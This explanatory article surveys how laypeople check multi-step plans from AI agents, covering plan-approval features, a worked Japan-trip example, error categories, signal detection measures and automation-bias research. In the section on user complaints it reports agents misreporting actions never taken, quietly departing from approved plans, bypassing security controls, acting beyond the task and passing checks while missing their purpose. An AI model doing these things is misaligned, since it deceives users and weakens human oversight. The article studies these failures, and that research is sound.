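# How non-experts verify multi-step plans produced by AI systems

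## What does it mean for a non-expert to verify an AI plan?

An AI plan is an ordered list of steps that an AI system proposes to carry out, shown to a person before or during the work. Most systems that write such plans are agents, which are programs built on a language model that can take actions such as running commands, filling in web forms or calling other software. The plan gives the user a chance to stop a mistake while doing so is still easy. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that a plan should in principle let the user verify that the system has understood the request and will follow a correct procedure.

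Many of the people who receive these plans are non-experts, or laypeople, meaning that they could not have produced a correct plan in that domain unaided. The term depends on the task, so a tax lawyer is a non-expert when reviewing a plan for a database. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, gives reason to doubt that a non-expert's approval means much. This doubt also applies beyond consumer software, because scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people who know less than the systems do, depends on people judging work they could not have done.

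In the usual arrangement, which engineers call plan-then-execute, the AI writes a plan and then carries it out step by step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an assistant of this kind, built to do everyday tasks in a simulated environment, such as exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking flights. The assistant wrote plans with up to three levels of detail. Each top-level step, together with its sub-steps, then became exactly one action, which was a call to another program with specific inputs, such as a flight search with the cities, date and time of day. In other systems, one step may stand for a group of actions.

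A trace is the record of an agent's steps, actions and reasons as it works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for everything an interface shows about the agent's progress, from the planned steps to citations and screenshots. An approval prompt is narrower than a plan because it covers only one action, which the user allows or refuses.

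### Where people meet plans

Plan approval is now a standard feature of coding agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can switch on a plan mode in which the agent reads files and writes a proposal but normally cannot edit the source until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed in "auto mode", approve it but review each edit individually, or send the agent back to keep planning. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. In auto mode, one approval covers all the routine edits that follow, and a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that also drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything, and that can enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous.

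Outside programming, Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a research plan that the user can edit before starting the search. Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets the user edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse consequential actions. In their example, a person buying museum tickets could change the plan so that the agent prefers the museum's own site to a reseller's, and would still have to approve the payment.

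Some products have since stopped showing plans by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the older side panel of this browser agent can ask the user to approve a plan listing the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. The newer panel shows no plan. By default, it reviews actions automatically and interrupts the user only when needed. Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions now normally start in auto mode, so users have to ask to see a plan. OpenAI has withdrawn its ChatGPT agent, which paused for confirmation before high-impact actions, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page directs people to a successor, ChatGPT Work.

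### An example: a week in Japan

Suppose a traveller in the United States asks an AI assistant to plan a week in Japan, with visits to Tokyo, Mount Fuji and Kyoto. The traveller wants to land on 10 May, fly home on 16 May and spend no more than $3,000 in total. The assistant proposes a plan with ten steps. The trip and its prices are invented.

1. Choose return flights, landing in Tokyo on 10 May and leaving on 17 May ($1,200).
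2. Choose a Tokyo hotel for three nights, 10 to 13 May ($390).
3. Choose a seven-day rail pass, which covers every bullet train at no extra charge ($340).
4. Visit museums and gardens in Tokyo on 11 and 12 May ($150).
5. Take a bus to Lake Kawaguchi, below Mount Fuji, on 13 May and stay one night ($120).
6. Reserve a hire car for that afternoon, to drive round the lakes ($90).
7. Travel to Kyoto by bus and bullet train on 14 May ($20 for the bus).
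8. Choose a Kyoto hotel for three nights, 14 to 17 May ($360).
9. Visit Hiroshima on 15 May and return to Tokyo on 17 May, both by Nozomi, the fastest bullet train, on the rail pass ($0).
10. Set aside $480 for meals, confirm the total of $2,950, and pay for all the bookings.

The plan has four faults. The first is that the flight home leaves on 17 May, a day later than the traveller asked. Counting seven nights instead of seven days could easily cause this mistake, and the hotel dates match the flight, so the plan is internally consistent. The traveller can still find the fault by comparing the plan with the request, which requires no knowledge of Japan.

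The costs add up to $3,150, $150 over the budget. Anyone with a calculator can discover this, although a printed total gives readers little reason to redo the sum. Correcting the date removes the cost of one night in Kyoto, but the trip still costs $3,030, $30 over the budget.

Step 3 gets the rail pass rule wrong, because pass holders must buy an extra ticket to ride the Nozomi. Few first-time visitors know that, but they could check it within minutes by searching. They would struggle to pick out the error, though, because the plan contains a couple of dozen claims about prices, routes and dates, and this one reads just like the true ones.

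Finally, the plan has no step for getting an international driving permit, which a visitor with an American licence needs to drive in Japan and must get at home before departure. A reviewer could look up every sentence in the plan, correct every error, and still arrive at the hire desk without the permit. Only someone who already knows about such permits, or who thinks to ask what a driver needs, would find this fault.

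What a layperson can check therefore depends on where the evidence is. Anyone can check the date and the sum. Someone who suspects the rail rule can check that too, but the permit is mostly beyond a layperson's ability to check. The seriousness of an error has little to do with how easy it is to catch, since a surcharge at the station is a nuisance while the missing permit cancels the drive. Laypeople also know different things. Someone who has hired cars abroad but never used a Japanese train might catch the missing permit and accept the rail rule.

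### What there is to judge

Approving such a plan involves several judgements that need different evidence. Users are most qualified to judge whether the plan matches their request, including the date and budget, because they made the request. Even this judgement takes more than checking off details, because what users want can change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI and saw their criteria for a correct result change as the task went on. A traveller, for example, may not realise that a private bathroom matters until they read the word "guesthouse" in the plan.

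Whether a plan's steps would work depends on facts about the world that non-experts are, by definition, poorly equipped to judge. In one task that He and colleagues used, the user wants to know the debt on a credit card, pay it from a savings account, and see the bills due in the next 30 days. The agent's plan has a step for each of these, so comparing the plan with the request reveals no problem. But the plan fails because the payment needs the full card number, the user gave only the last five digits, and no step looks up the full number.

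Nobody can tell when approving a plan whether the agent will follow it. He et al. also asked their agent to arrange a trip to Japan from 1 to 7 October, with a ceiling on hotel prices, and rated its plan correct. During execution, the agent selected the wrong one of the proposed routes, and the error carried over into the hotel booking. Even the most careful reading of the plan could not have prevented this. A user would have to check the trace or, more safely, the bookings themselves, because a trace may contain the agent's own mistaken account of what it did.

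### How plans go wrong

No standard list of plan errors exists. Ghosh and colleagues found no comprehensive taxonomy in earlier work, so they defined four categories for their experiment: missing steps, incorrect steps, steps in the wrong order, and superfluous steps. *VerifyLLM* (2025), a study of robot plans, identified similar categories by analysing the plans that five small language models produced for 71 instructions. All five models left out necessary actions, put actions in the wrong order, and added an average of seven to ten superfluous actions. Those models were tiny by current standards, and the assistant that He and colleagues built ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date. Such studies show what kinds of error occur but are a poor guide to how often current systems make them.

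A superfluous step can cause errors. In a study by He and colleagues, an agent's plan for booking a television repair ended with a needless step for notifying the user. The agent had no suitable action for this step, and when it ran without supervision it submitted the repair request a second time. An incorrect step can also be hard to spot if the reader doesn't know how the agent carries out a plan. In the study's currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions under one top-level step. The agent turned each top-level step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

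Order matters most when a step is hard to undo. If the Japan plan listed paying for the flights as step 1 and adding up the costs as step 10, the traveller would learn about the overspend only after buying the flights. Ghosh and colleagues defined this category but included no misordered plan in their five tasks, so their experiment cannot show whether people notice one.

Often a step is right but one of its details is wrong. On the five-point scale that He and colleagues used to rate plans, a plan that covers the task but has missing or wrong details still gets a four. The scale measures how close a plan is to a correct one, not how much harm its errors could do, so a plan with one wrong digit in a flight date can get a four and still spoil the trip. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a test of planning by AI agents, sorts faulty steps into six types: misunderstanding the goal, concluding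 too early, violating an explicit constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and referring to tools or data that do not exist. The late flight violates an explicit constraint. The rail-pass rule does not clearly fit any type, because the types mostly cover conflicts with the request, earlier steps or the tools' specifications, and the rule is a false claim about Japan.

Unstated assumptions are harder to list because a reviewer has no text to mark as wrong. Ghosh and colleagues point out that plan steps rest on implicit assumptions about what the task requires, which sources are reliable and which strategy is suitable. Step 6 of the Japan plan assumes that the traveller may legally drive. The missing permit is therefore both a missing step and an unstated assumption, and a reviewer is more likely to find it by asking what step 6 takes for granted than by rereading the list for gaps.

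### What users report

The errors above come from researchers' categories and test tasks, whereas Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) started from users' complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find those describing an agent that did a task differently from how the user expected. These 4,367 posts contained 6,623 failures, which fall into 23 categories and seven groups.

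| Group | Share of reported failures | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | The agent ignores an instruction or departs from the plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | The agent works on things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent sounds surer than it should |
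| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | The agent passes a check and misses its purpose |

Only 117 failures, or 1.8 percent, involved plans that diverged from the task or complicated it needlessly. In 763 failures, the AI departed from the expected course of execution, which included departures from plans the user had approved. The researchers paraphrase one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

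People can post only about failures they noticed, so the posts don't show that plans are mostly sound. A traveller turned away at the hire desk may blame the desk or the country before the plan. The shares also don't measure how common each failure is. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered, the answers bore no relation to the ranking on Reddit. Unaided memory was not a better measure, since only 36 of the 73 could recall a specific failure of this kind before they saw the descriptions.

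The same people rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The two ratings were negatively correlated across the 23 categories (rank correlation −0.61), so people mostly expected to miss the failures they thought most serious. Bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work the agent had not done were all rated both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, from 14 to 17 raters per category, and nobody tested whether the raters would have missed the failures. The raters used agents frequently and 45 percent worked in software engineering, so a layperson reviewing the same work would probably notice less.

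## How do researchers measure whether people catch errors in a plan?

Researchers usually put errors into some plans on purpose (seeded errors) and leave others sound, so they know the correct verdict on each plan before anyone reviews it. Participants then accept, reject or comment on each plan, and the researchers compare these answers with the correct verdicts. This lets them count the errors people miss, which they couldn't do by asking users which failures they would notice.

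### A typical experiment

Ghosh and colleagues used this design with five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, wrote the plans, and for three of the tasks the researchers told it what type of error to include. Each flawed plan contained exactly one error. The researchers inspected the plans by hand and showed the same ones to all participants. Letting the AI write a new plan for each person would be more realistic, but some people would then get easier errors than others.

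Each plan came with a draft of the finished text, and any error in the plan carried over into the draft. This excluded mistakes the agent might make in following a plan. It also gave participants a second place to find the error, so the results don't show how well people would catch errors from the plan alone.

Participants then wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the seeded error. Written feedback is useful because people can reject a flawed plan for reasons unrelated to the error. Someone who turns down the Japan plan because the Kyoto hotel sounds dull hasn't noticed the missing driving permit, but if participants could only click "accept" or "reject", researchers would count this as catching the error. But someone has to decide whether a vague complaint refers to the seeded error.

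Ghosh and colleagues also asked participants to rate how ready the AI's work was, both before and after the step in which some groups answered questions about the plan. They counted any change in the rating, up or down. This measures whether people reconsidered, but a changed rating may be worse than the original.

### What the scores mean

The hit rate is the share of flawed plans that a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans the reviewer rejects. Accepting a flawed plan is overreliance, so a hit rate of 60 percent means an overreliance rate of 40 percent. Rejecting a sound plan is underreliance, so the underreliance rate is the false-alarm rate. An experiment needs both kinds of plan, because if all the plans were flawed, someone who rejected everything unread would get a perfect score.

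Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definitions of reliance confuse following the AI too often with following it about as often as one should but on the wrong occasions. They measure each failing by how much worse a person does than a rational decision-maker with the same information. This requires knowing what the person would have answered without the AI. A layperson has no such answer, so the method is hard to apply to plan review.

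In some experiments, researchers ask participants about trust instead of asking for a decision. He et al. asked participants whether they trusted that executing a plan could give a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant said yes to a sound plan, meaning one with the top rating of five, or no to any other plan. Three of the six plans were sound, so trusting every plan or trusting none would score 0.50. The 248 participants also averaged 0.50, but they scored much better on sound plans than on flawed ones.

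People sometimes notice a flaw in a result and still accept it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed one person who saw that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. A record of accepted and rejected results would not distinguish this person from someone who had noticed nothing.

Researchers also measure time and effort. People may approve a plan quickly because the display is clear or because they barely looked, so review times mean little without hit and false-alarm rates. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also asked participants how long each task would take by hand, which matters because an agent saves no time if checking its work takes longer than doing the task.

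Many studies measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Ghosh and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 and left out physical demand, whereas He and colleagues rated each item from −7 to 7. Readers can therefore compare conditions within each study, but not raw scores between the two.

### Separating skill from caution

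A reviewer who rejects more plans can raise their hit rate, but their false-alarm rate will rise too. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer can tell flawed plans from sound ones and how readily they reject plans. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people oversee AI.

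Applied to plans, the theory assumes that each plan arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed plans arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound plans look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The reviewer rejects a plan when suspicion passes a certain threshold. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, two formulas describe the reviewer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

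c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the reviewer's sensitivity. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the reviewer's average suspicion of flawed plans and of sound plans. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed plans from sound ones. The second measure, c, is the response criterion, which gives the position of the threshold. When c is 0, the threshold lies midway between the two averages, and a positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval.

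Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 plans, of which 100 are flawed. A reviewer rejects 60 percent of the flawed plans and 10 percent of the sound ones, giving 60 correct rejections and 90 false alarms. Of the 850 plans the reviewer approves, 40 are flawed, or 4.7 percent, down from 10 percent before the review. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′, is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and the response bias, c, is about 0.5.

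This reviewer makes the right decision on 870 of the 1,000 plans, an accuracy of 87 percent. Someone who approved every plan without reading it would be right 90 percent of the time. The table compares these two reviewers with one who rejects 15 percent of plans at random and one who has the same sensitivity as the first but a lower threshold.

| Reviewer | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Accuracy | Plans approved | Flawed share of approved plans | d′ |
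|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 60% | 10% | 87% | 85% | 4.7% | 1.5 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 10% | Undefined |
| Rejects at random | 15% | 15% | 78% | 85% | 10% | 0 |
| Same sensitivity, more suspicious | 78% | 22% | 78% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.5 |

The random and the suspicious reviewer are equally accurate, although the random one has no skill and the suspicious one lets through the fewest flawed plans. Accuracy also depends on the share of wrong answers the researchers include. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people a flowchart of an agent's work, participants judged 39 percent of the wrong answers and 92 percent of the right answers correctly. Their overall accuracy was 57 percent, because two in three answers were wrong. If only one in ten had been wrong, the same rates would have given an accuracy of 86 percent.

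Separating the two measures also helps researchers choose a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold. Remedies that work on the threshold would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults. If a warning on a plan raised hits from 60 to 78 percent and false alarms from 10 to 22 percent, it would only have made people more suspicious. The warning might still be worth adding, but it would lead to many more needless rejections.

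*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos. It counts following correct advice as a hit, which is the reverse of the labels used here. This changes the sign of c but not d′. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4. The figure may not hold for plans, because these people already had an opinion and mostly kept it, whereas a layperson reading a plan may have none.

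The formulas rely on the assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for flawed and sound plans. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal widths especially doubtful, and note that researchers can test the assumption with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. Suspicion probably varies more for flawed plans, since a layperson may easily spot a wrong date but not notice that a permit is missing.

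Testing each participant on only a few plans causes a further problem, because z is infinite at rates of 0 and 100 percent. With three flawed and three sound plans, many participants will have such a rate. A common correction adds half a case to each of the four possible outcomes (hit, miss, false alarm and correct approval), but even a perfect score on six plans then gives a d′ of only 2.3. Researchers therefore learn little about any one person from so few plans.

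### Why a high approval rate can be reasonable

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. Suppose a company finds in its logs that users approve 96 percent of the plans they see. If only one plan in a hundred is flawed, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent.

Even an imperfect reviewer may be right to approve nearly everything. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how to find the best threshold from the frequency of the signal, the observer's sensitivity, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. If correct decisions cost nothing, the standard result for plan review is:

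β* = (share of sound plans ÷ share of flawed plans) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The reviewer should reject a plan only if a flawed plan is at least β* times as likely as a sound one to raise the level of suspicion the reviewer feels. When 10 percent of plans are flawed and approving a flawed plan is as bad as rejecting a sound one, β* is 9. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should then reject only about 25 percent of the flawed plans and 1.4 percent of the sound ones, which means approving 96 percent of all plans.

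If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, β* falls to 1, and the best threshold is the one used by the suspicious reviewer in the table, who approves 72 percent of plans. Approving 96 percent may therefore be sensible when the plans reorganise photographs but reckless when they move money. To find out whether a user is approving too many plans, the company would have to check a sample of approved plans for flaws or seed some errors itself.

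### What length does to these numbers

Longer plans are more likely to contain an error. If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 20-step plan has an 82 percent chance of being error-free (0.99^20), and a 50-step plan has a 61 percent chance.

A reviewer is also more likely to make mistakes on a longer plan. Someone who catches each error 80 percent of the time will catch all five errors in a plan only 33 percent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). A reviewer who wrongly objects to 2 percent of sound steps has a 64 percent chance of objecting at least once to a flawless 50-step plan.

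All these figures assume that an error in one step doesn't make an error in another more likely, and that catching or missing one error doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. The first assumption is often false for real plans. In the Japan plan, for example, a single mistake caused both the late flight home and the extra hotel night. When errors cluster like this, more plans are error-free than the calculation predicts, and the flawed plans contain more errors than it predicts.

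Reviewers break the second assumption, since a person who knows nothing about Japanese trains will probably miss every error about them. In the extreme case, where a reviewer catches either all five errors or none, the chance of catching all five is 80 percent. A reviewer who stops reading at the first error would have less than a 33 percent chance. Experiments provide little evidence of where real people fall in this range if they use plans of four to six steps with at most one error each, as Ghosh and colleagues did.

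### How far the results apply outside the experiment

Many participants are crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. He and colleagues paid theirs £8.10 an hour, plus £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result, up to £0.60 over six tasks. One task was the simulated $12,000 credit-card payment, and people would probably take more care with their own money. However, the researchers kept only 248 of the 347 people they recruited. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check and four people who produced more than three low-quality plans. Such exclusions are normal in online research, but they remove some of the careless reviewers who would use a real product.

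Participants also review plans for requests that somebody else wrote, so unlike real users, they cannot check a plan against wishes that the request leaves out. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found similar weaknesses in studies of AI systems that explain their output. Too few studies tested the people who would use the system, and many used tasks without a real context. The studies also had conflicting results on whether people showed automation bias.

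Taking part in an experiment may make people more alert to errors. Ghosh and colleagues asked participants to report any issues and offered a bonus for high-quality feedback, which no product does when it shows a plan. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted from documents. What participants learned before they started affected how well they found errors. Hit rates from people who are looking for errors are therefore probably higher than those of ordinary users.

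Errors are also far more common in experiments than they should be in a product people would use. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of a new display for checking web agents, gave participants four right and four wrong answers, and other studies use similar proportions.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Flawed or wrong | Accuracy of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 248 | Plans and their execution | 3 of 6 | 50% |
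| Ghosh and colleagues | 214 | Plans with drafts | 3 of 5 | 40% |
| *HANSEL* | 14 | Answers from web agents | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Answers from a web agent | 2 of 3 for each display | 33% |

Researchers make flawed plans common in these studies because, if only one plan in a hundred were flawed, each participant would have to read hundreds of plans to see a handful of errors. But people who have just found errors will look for more, and people tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones. These studies therefore probably overestimate how often people would catch errors in plans from a system that is usually right.

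The correct verdict on a plan can be disputed. In a study by He and colleagues, the currency plan scored two out of five because it put both transactions in one step. The tutorial explained the rule against this, but the plan would look sensible to anyone who had forgotten it. The study also asked participants about a plan's outcome but scored their answers by the quality of the written plan, which did not always match the outcome. Without user involvement, the agent completed the credit-card task correctly 78 percent of the time despite the flaw in its plan, but completed the Japan trip task correctly only 6 percent of the time with a plan that had top marks. The scoring still counted trust in the first plan and distrust of the second as mistakes. The correct verdict is even harder to establish when the fault is unfairness because, as Langer and colleagues point out, researchers must first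 choose a standard of fairness.

Finally, scoring is difficult when users' criteria differ or shift during a task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium whose ticket prices varied by day. Three participants noticed the variation. One might use the average price, another the highest and another the weekend price, and each choice gives a different answer. In another task, a participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

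The researchers had to adapt their scoring to such cases. In their first study, they changed the definition of a correct result whenever a user changed the goal. In the second, they realised partway through that "insufficient information" was a valid answer to several questions, and decided which ones before analysing the data. Scoring against fixed answers would have been simpler, but it would have counted the person with five recipes as having missed an error. Asking people what they noticed, and then separately whether they would go ahead, would avoid that scoring mistake.

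## Why do people accept what an automated system proposes?

Research on automation bias began with aircraft, as computers took over more of the navigation and monitoring in the cockpit. The aviation industry introduced these computers to reduce human error, but psychologists suspected that they also created new kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, describes two. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A traveller who approves the Japan plan without noticing the missing driving permit makes an omission error, and one who believes its claim about the rail pass makes a commission error.

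### The flight simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did the same simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

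For half the students, an automated aid announced the events and displayed the correct response, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew not to follow the aid.

| Average result per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
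|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, while students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the aid's wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. Yet the aided group did better over the whole session, because the aid was usually right and its prompts helped.

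On average, the students estimated that 82 percent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent. They relied on it too much even though they underrated its accuracy, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning that "AI can make mistakes."

A person might follow a wrong instruction because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. Across 18 versions of the problem, they mostly chose the more reliable source and, on average, did not favor the computer. A similar experiment about an overheating car gave the same result. Skitka concluded that commission errors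 come mainly from not looking.

These choices were imagined, and participants had no joystick to distract them, so they are weaker evidence than the flight task. If the conclusion is right, though, most travellers would reject the claim about the rail pass when the railway's own rule appeared beside it. But the screen usually shows someone reviewing a plan nothing to check it against.

Skitka also tested remedies with 144 students in the flight task. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, telling people that they must verify each one, and giving them a second crew member had no effect. People who were taught about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for people with the usual training. But this teaching did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction at least gives people something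 to check.

### Pilots and clinicians

Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly airline-type scenarios in cockpits with computer displays. Pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they often "remembered" seeing cues that fit the situation but had not been there. A user's sincere statement that they checked a plan is therefore weak evidence that they did.

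In medicine, the best-known estimate comes from a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012). *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) gives a fuller version of the review. Goddard pooled four studies in which some clinicians worked with faulty computer output and others worked without it. Those with the faulty output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54 percent), compared with 172 of 407 (42 percent) for those without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

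The 26 percent increase in errors applies only to cases where the computer was wrong, and the clinicians made many errors in those cases without any help. The result is often shortened to "automation raises errors by 26 percent", which is misleading because it leaves this out. Three of the four studies were about reading electrocardiograms, so the figure may not apply to other work.

A stricter measure counts only cases in which someone switched from a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the system. Goddard found four studies that reported this, with rates of 6 to 11 percent of cases. In one of them, users replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 6 percent of consultations, but replaced a wrong diagnosis with a correct one in 12 percent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images,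 first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in about 7 percent of cases, although the AI improved their performance overall.

### How attention moves away from a reliable system

The most influential explanation is by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both automation bias and complacency (insufficient monitoring of an automated system) to how people allocate attention.

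When a person has more tasks than they can attend to at once and a system handles one of them reliably, they shift their attention to the others. They may stop looking at the automated task, or look at it without taking in what they see. Usually nothing bad happens, so checking seems unnecessary and they check less the next time. This continues until they notice a failure, after which they trust the system less and check more for a while.

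People don't learn to be careful from errors they miss or blame on something other than the system, so they keep accepting what it proposes. This is a particular problem for laypeople, who miss more of these errors.

Several findings fit this account. Goddard describes experiments in which people monitored a system better when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant, and another in which experience with a particular system made monitoring worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was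 wrong, compared with 82.3 percent when it was correct. The study does not show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed to this difference.

Rosbach and colleagues note that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, so competing tasks cannot fully explain it. The difficulty of verifying the output may be enough to cause it. In their experiment, a time limit did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

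### When not checking is sensible

Skipping a check can also be a reasonable decision. Reading a plan closely takes time, and most of that time produces nothing if most plans are sound. Someone who wants to minimise their expected losses should skip the check when

c > p × h × L

Here c is the time and effort that checking takes, p is the probability that the plan is flawed, h is the probability that the check would find the flaw, and L is the loss that finding it would prevent. If the reviewer sometimes rejects sound plans, c also includes the expected loss from those rejections.

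Suppose checking the claims in a travel plan takes half an hour, which the traveller values at $12. One plan in ten has a flaw that would cost $150, and a check would find it 60 percent of the time. The check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × $150 = $9, so it isn't worth doing. If the flaw would cost $1,000, the average saving is $60 and the traveller should check. But if the assistant improves until only one plan in a hundred has such a flaw, the average saving falls to $6, and skipping the check is sensible again.

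Suppose a travel agent could check the first plan in five minutes, at a cost of $2, and would find the flaw 90 percent of the time. Checking would save the agent $13.50 on average, so the agent should check the plan even though the traveller, who would lose the same amount from the flaw, should not. Laypeople have less reason to check than experts do because their checks take longer and find fewer flaws. Explanations that make flaws quicker to find would lower the cost of checking and could make it worthwhile for laypeople.

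The inequality understates the value of an occasional check, because a person who never checks has no way to learn p. The user may also count only their own losses, so skipping the check may be sensible for them even when an agent's mistake would harm a customer or a colleague.

### Telling bias from good sense

Both explanations predict that people will check a reliable system less, so that finding alone doesn't show which is right. This applies even to the main comparison in the flight experiment. Students without the aid had to watch the map and gauges to catch all 100 events, whereas students with it could gain little from watching beyond catching the six events it failed to announce. They also lost no money by missing an event.

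Other results from the experiment are harder to explain as good sense. The gauges were on the same screen as the aid's messages, so the students could check an instruction at a glance, and they believed that almost one instruction in five was wrong. They seem to have given up accuracy for no measurable benefit. Skipping the glance could have left them more attention for the joystick, but they kept the symbol no closer to the target than the unaided group did, and they reported just as much effort.

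The pilots' false memories also point towards bias, since someone who has decided that a check isn't worthwhile should know that they skipped it.

Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (correlation −0.44), which could support either explanation. They may have checked more because they expected more errors, as the inequality implies they should, or they may have expected more errors because their checks had found some. Skitka's discussion describes this relationship the other way round, but the correlation is negative and is with the estimated error rate.

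A better test would measure what each person believes about p and h, set c and L with real money, and record which steps they check. People who are weighing costs should check more when L rises and less when c rises. Biased people would skip checks even when c is low and L is high, or check no more than before after learning that the system had become less reliable. The test could also identify people who respond sensibly to a mistaken belief about p. They would need accurate information about the system's error rate, which would do little for someone whose attention has drifted.

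### Evidence from language models

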